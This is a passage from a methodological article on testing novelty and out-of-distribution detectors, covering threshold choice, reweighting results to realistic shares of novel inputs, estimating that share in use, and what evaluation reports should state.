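An operator who must keep false alarms below a limit can allow for this scatter by setting a stricter threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to find one that keeps the rate below a target with a chosen probability. To be 90% sure of staying below 5%, the operator would set the threshold to flag about 4% of 1,000 familiar inputs, or 4.7% of 10,000. Novello and colleagues propose similar corrections to AUROC and FPR95 that make overestimating performance unlikely. They have in mind safety-critical systems and certification, where overestimating performance is worse than underestimating it.

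A threshold that sounds strict can cause many false alarms if its standard deviation is measured over the wrong time span. The program that Huang and colleagues studied reports an event when a price moves in two minutes by more than ten times the standard deviation of one-second movements. Prices normally move about eleven times as much over two minutes as over one second, so the program flags 36% of windows in which nothing has happened. A threshold of three standard deviations of two-minute movements would flag 0.27%. In a simulation where 2% of windows contained a real event, precision was 5% with the first threshold and 88% with the second.

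### Calculate results for several shares

Once the threshold is fixed, the tester can reweight the results, which means counting each input more or less heavily so that the test represents a different mixture. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give a formula for precision. If π is the share in the test and π₀ the share of interest, then

calibrated precision = correct detections / (correct detections + w × false alarms)

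w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

In the equal mixture of 10,000 inputs, the example detector makes 3,500 correct detections and 250 false alarms. For π₀ = 0.01, each false alarm has weight w = 99, so the 250 false alarms count as 24,750 and precision is 3,500 / (3,500 + 24,750), or 12%. The precision formula gives the same result from D and F.

*Calibrated average precision* applies the same weight at every threshold. The tester goes down the ranking from the highest score, calculates calibrated precision at each novel input, and takes the mean. Suppose the ranking of six inputs is novel, familiar, familiar, novel, familiar, familiar. Ordinary precision is 100% at the first novel input and 50% at the second, so average precision is 75%. For π₀ = 0.01, w is 49.5. Calibrated precision is 100% at the first novel input but only 2 / (2 + 99), or 2%, at the second, so calibrated average precision is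 51%.

The remaining 100% shows that reweighting can't account for false alarms that a test was too small to contain. No familiar input in this tiny test scored above the first novel one, and multiplying zero false alarms by 49.5 still gives zero. Among thousands of familiar inputs, some would probably have scored higher.

The same approach works for other measures of a detector that doesn't adapt. The tester gives each novel input a weight of π₀/π and each familiar one a weight of (1 − π₀)/(1 − π), then calculates total error, selective risk or the area under the risk-coverage curve from the weighted inputs.

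Some researchers instead discard inputs until the test has the share they want. Siblini and colleagues compared this method with their formula on credit-card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. The average over 1,000 random subsamples was very close to the formula's result, but a single subsample is much noisier because it discards information.

Brabec and colleagues measured this noise with a classifier that detected agamas, a kind of lizard, in the ImageNet validation images. One image in 1,000 showed an agama. To raise the share to 1%, they randomly discarded about nine tenths of the other images, which left 5,000 images in total. The curves of precision against detection rate varied considerably across 30 such draws. Reweighting used every image, so it needed no random draw. They criticise Pendlebury and colleagues for discarding apps to set the malware share in *TESSERACT*.

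Discarding positives can be just as harmful. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues removed hijacked sessions to reach each attack rate. At a 2% rate, the 825 harmless sessions left room for only about 17 of the 831 hijacked ones, and the logistic regression's interval was 2.46 times wider than the one from reweighting.

The tester still has to choose values for π₀. Siblini and colleagues recommend the lowest share that the operator expects, because it gives the worst case. That holds for precision, but selective risk is worst at the highest share, and total error usually is too when the threshold flags few familiar inputs. A report should therefore cover both ends of the plausible range. Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting precision against π, with a logarithmic scale for π so that 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% are equally far apart. They also show that changing π can reverse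 the ranking of two classifiers on both F1 and AUPR, so a researcher who reported results at only one share could pick the share that favoured their own method.

Setting π₀ to 0.5 for every test would make results comparable, but it would defeat the purpose of using precision. On four datasets with less than 1% positives, Siblini and colleagues found that model rankings based on measures calibrated to 0.5 were closer to AUROC rankings than to rankings based on the original precision-based measures.

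### Run adaptive detectors on real streams

Reweighting doesn't work for an adaptive detector, because the mixture changes the detector's scores. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, TINS's miss rate was about five times as high at a familiar-to-novel ratio of 50:1 as in an equal mixture. The tester has to reset the detector and run it on a separate stream for each share.

All streams should have the same length, so that a change in π isn't mixed up with a change in the time available for learning. The order of inputs should resemble real use. If animals appear in bursts of consecutive frames, a random shuffle breaks up the bursts and makes it a different test.

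These runs are noisy because novel inputs are rare. A stream of 100,000 inputs at π = 0.001 contains only 100 novel ones. Repeating the run with different novel inputs helps reduce the noise and also shows how much the result depends on early mistakes.

A tester can reduce the noise further by saving copies of the detector at several points in the stream, switching off learning in each copy, and running it on a large separate set of familiar and novel inputs. The stream needs a realistic share of novel inputs because that share determines what the detector learns, but the separate set can contain whatever numbers of each measure D and F best. The tester can then reweight each copy's results because the copy no longer changes. AdaODD did part of this by running familiar images through the adapted detector afterwards.

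### Estimate the share in use

An operator can estimate π from how often the detector flags something. The flagged fraction is πD + (1 − π)F, and solving for π gives

π = (flagged fraction − F) / (D − F)

Suppose the detector flags 3% of inputs in use, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Then π is 1% / 78%, or 1.3%. The estimate depends heavily on F:

| False-alarm rate, F | Estimated π |
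|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 2.5% | 0.65% |
| 3.0% | 0% |
| 3.5% | −0.65% |

An error of half a percentage point in F halves the estimate. An error in D matters less. If D is 60% instead of 80%, the estimate rises only from 1.3% to 1.7%.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct surveys for inaccurate medical tests. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) applies it to a disputed survey of coronavirus antibodies in California, in which 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the estimated share of people with antibodies is 1.3%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. But the false-alarm rate came from only 401 samples known to be negative, two of which tested positive. When Gelman and Carpenter allowed for the uncertainty in both rates, the 95% interval ran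 from 0 to 1.8%, so nearly all the survey's positive results could have been false.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the standard error that includes the uncertainty in D and F. Suppose the operator in the example above measured D on 1,000 novel test inputs and F on 1,000 familiar ones, and then observes 100,000 inputs in use. The 95% interval for π runs from about 0.2% to 2.4%, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from F. With 100,000 familiar test inputs, the interval would run from 1.1% to 1.5%.

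The flagged fraction also provides a check on F. If the detector flags novel inputs more often than familiar ones, the flagged fraction can't be below F, apart from sampling noise. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* used this fact to put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate in Slovakia's mass testing programme. It assumed that every positive result might be false, calculated an upper limit on the rate of positives in each county, and took the lowest. An operator could do the same with the day or site with the fewest flags. A clearly negative estimate of π means that the F measured in the test is too high for the conditions in use.

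If people can label some inputs, the operator can avoid F altogether. Among flagged inputs, the novel ones make up πD divided by the flagged fraction, so

π = precision × flagged fraction / D

In the example, about 34% of flags are correct. Checking 300 randomly chosen flagged inputs would measure that figure to within about 5 points and, if D is right, π to within about 0.2 points. Neither method can count a kind of novel input that the detector almost never flags. To find those inputs, people have to check a random sample of the inputs it doesn't flag.

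### Where reweighting goes wrong

Reweighting assumes that scores within each group have the same distribution in the test and in use, so that only the group sizes differ.

This fails if the test has too few hard familiar inputs. The logistic regression of Abbasi and colleagues flagged "hard negatives" far more often than ordinary harmless sessions. Its overall false-alarm rate of 19% therefore applies only to the test's mixture, in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard. If 5% were hard in use, the rate would be about 13%. If a test reports a separate rate for each kind of input, a tester who knows how common each kind is can also reweight the kinds within a group.

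Changed conditions are harder to correct for. Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on four kinds of agent task, such as email and coding, and tested them on a fifth, still setting the threshold on training data. The logistic regression's false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 32%, depending on the kind of task, to between 50% and 72%. A detector based on numerical representations of each step had flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions in the standard test. On three unfamiliar kinds of task it flagged 5% to 11%, and on the other two it caught only 35% and 62% of attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 11% and an attack rate of 2%, precision can't exceed about 16%, even if the detector catches every attack.

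They also tried to correct the thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions from the new kind of task, setting them so that the fraction flagged matched the original test. This lowered the logistic regression's false-alarm rate to between 22% and 31%, still too high for rare attacks. With a 2% attack rate, the neural network's detection rate fell to between 12% and 27%. The operator needs some labelled inputs from the actual system to check the false-alarm and detection rates.

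A detection rate measured on one kind of novel input may not hold for another. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ways to estimate AUROC without labels, tested one detector for CIFAR-10 classifiers on 150 novel datasets, including satellite images, butterflies and cracks in surfaces. Its AUROC ranged from about 57% to 100%. If a test used one of the easiest datasets, reweighting its results to a realistic share of novel inputs would not show how the detector would perform on one of the hardest. Testers can't cover every kind of novel input, but they can report the detection rate for each kind they test and calculate precision from the lowest rate as well as the average.

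The share of novel inputs may also change with the conditions. Large animals are probably more common on country roads at dusk, when camera images are worse. A single pair of rates can't represent both noon and dusk, so the tester should measure D and F separately for each and weight the results by the amount of driving at each time.

### Comparing detectors or deciding whether to use one

Equal mixing is a good choice when using AUROC to compare detectors that don't adapt, because AUROC doesn't depend on π. If a detector is near chance, equal numbers of novel and familiar inputs also give the smallest standard error in AUROC for a given total number of inputs. McDermott and colleagues distinguish general comparisons between models, where thresholds and the costs of errors are typically unknown, from decisions about a specific application, where people can estimate them. In a general comparison,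 making up a "realistic" share would add an arbitrary choice, and discarding novel inputs to reach that share would add noise.

A decision about deployment should be based on a realistic share of novel inputs, because the operator has to know how many alarms people will check and how many errors will get through. AUROC doesn't give either number, and Brabec and colleagues add that it can depend mostly on parts of the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate is too high for any practical use. Accuracy in a balanced test doesn't give them either. The two detectors of AI-generated faces described earlier had the same accuracy in a balanced test, but their projected precision at a 1% share was very different.

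For detectors that don't adapt, researchers can use one dataset with enough familiar inputs both to compare AUROC on the data as collected and to calculate precision and errors for the shares expected in use. A paper that reports only AUROC doesn't need to justify its share of novel inputs, but it has no basis for claiming that a detector is ready for use. For adaptive detectors, even a comparison by AUROC should include streams with realistic shares, because the share of novel inputs could change which detector is best.

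### What a report should state

Abbasi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both end with recommendations for reporting, and several of the items below follow theirs.

- The number of novel and familiar inputs in the test, what counts as one input (a frame, a session, an object), and roughly how many are independent.
- What counts as novel, and which group the paper treats as positive.
- How the researchers chose the threshold, and on which data.
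- The detection rate for each kind of novel input and the false-alarm rate for each kind of familiar input, with confidence intervals.
- Precision and total error at several stated values of π, with selective risk and coverage if a classifier answers the accepted inputs.
- Where those values of π come from, or a plain statement that they are only illustrations.
- The assumed cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, if it influenced the threshold.
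- For an adaptive detector, the length, order and share of novel inputs of each stream, and how much the results varied between runs.
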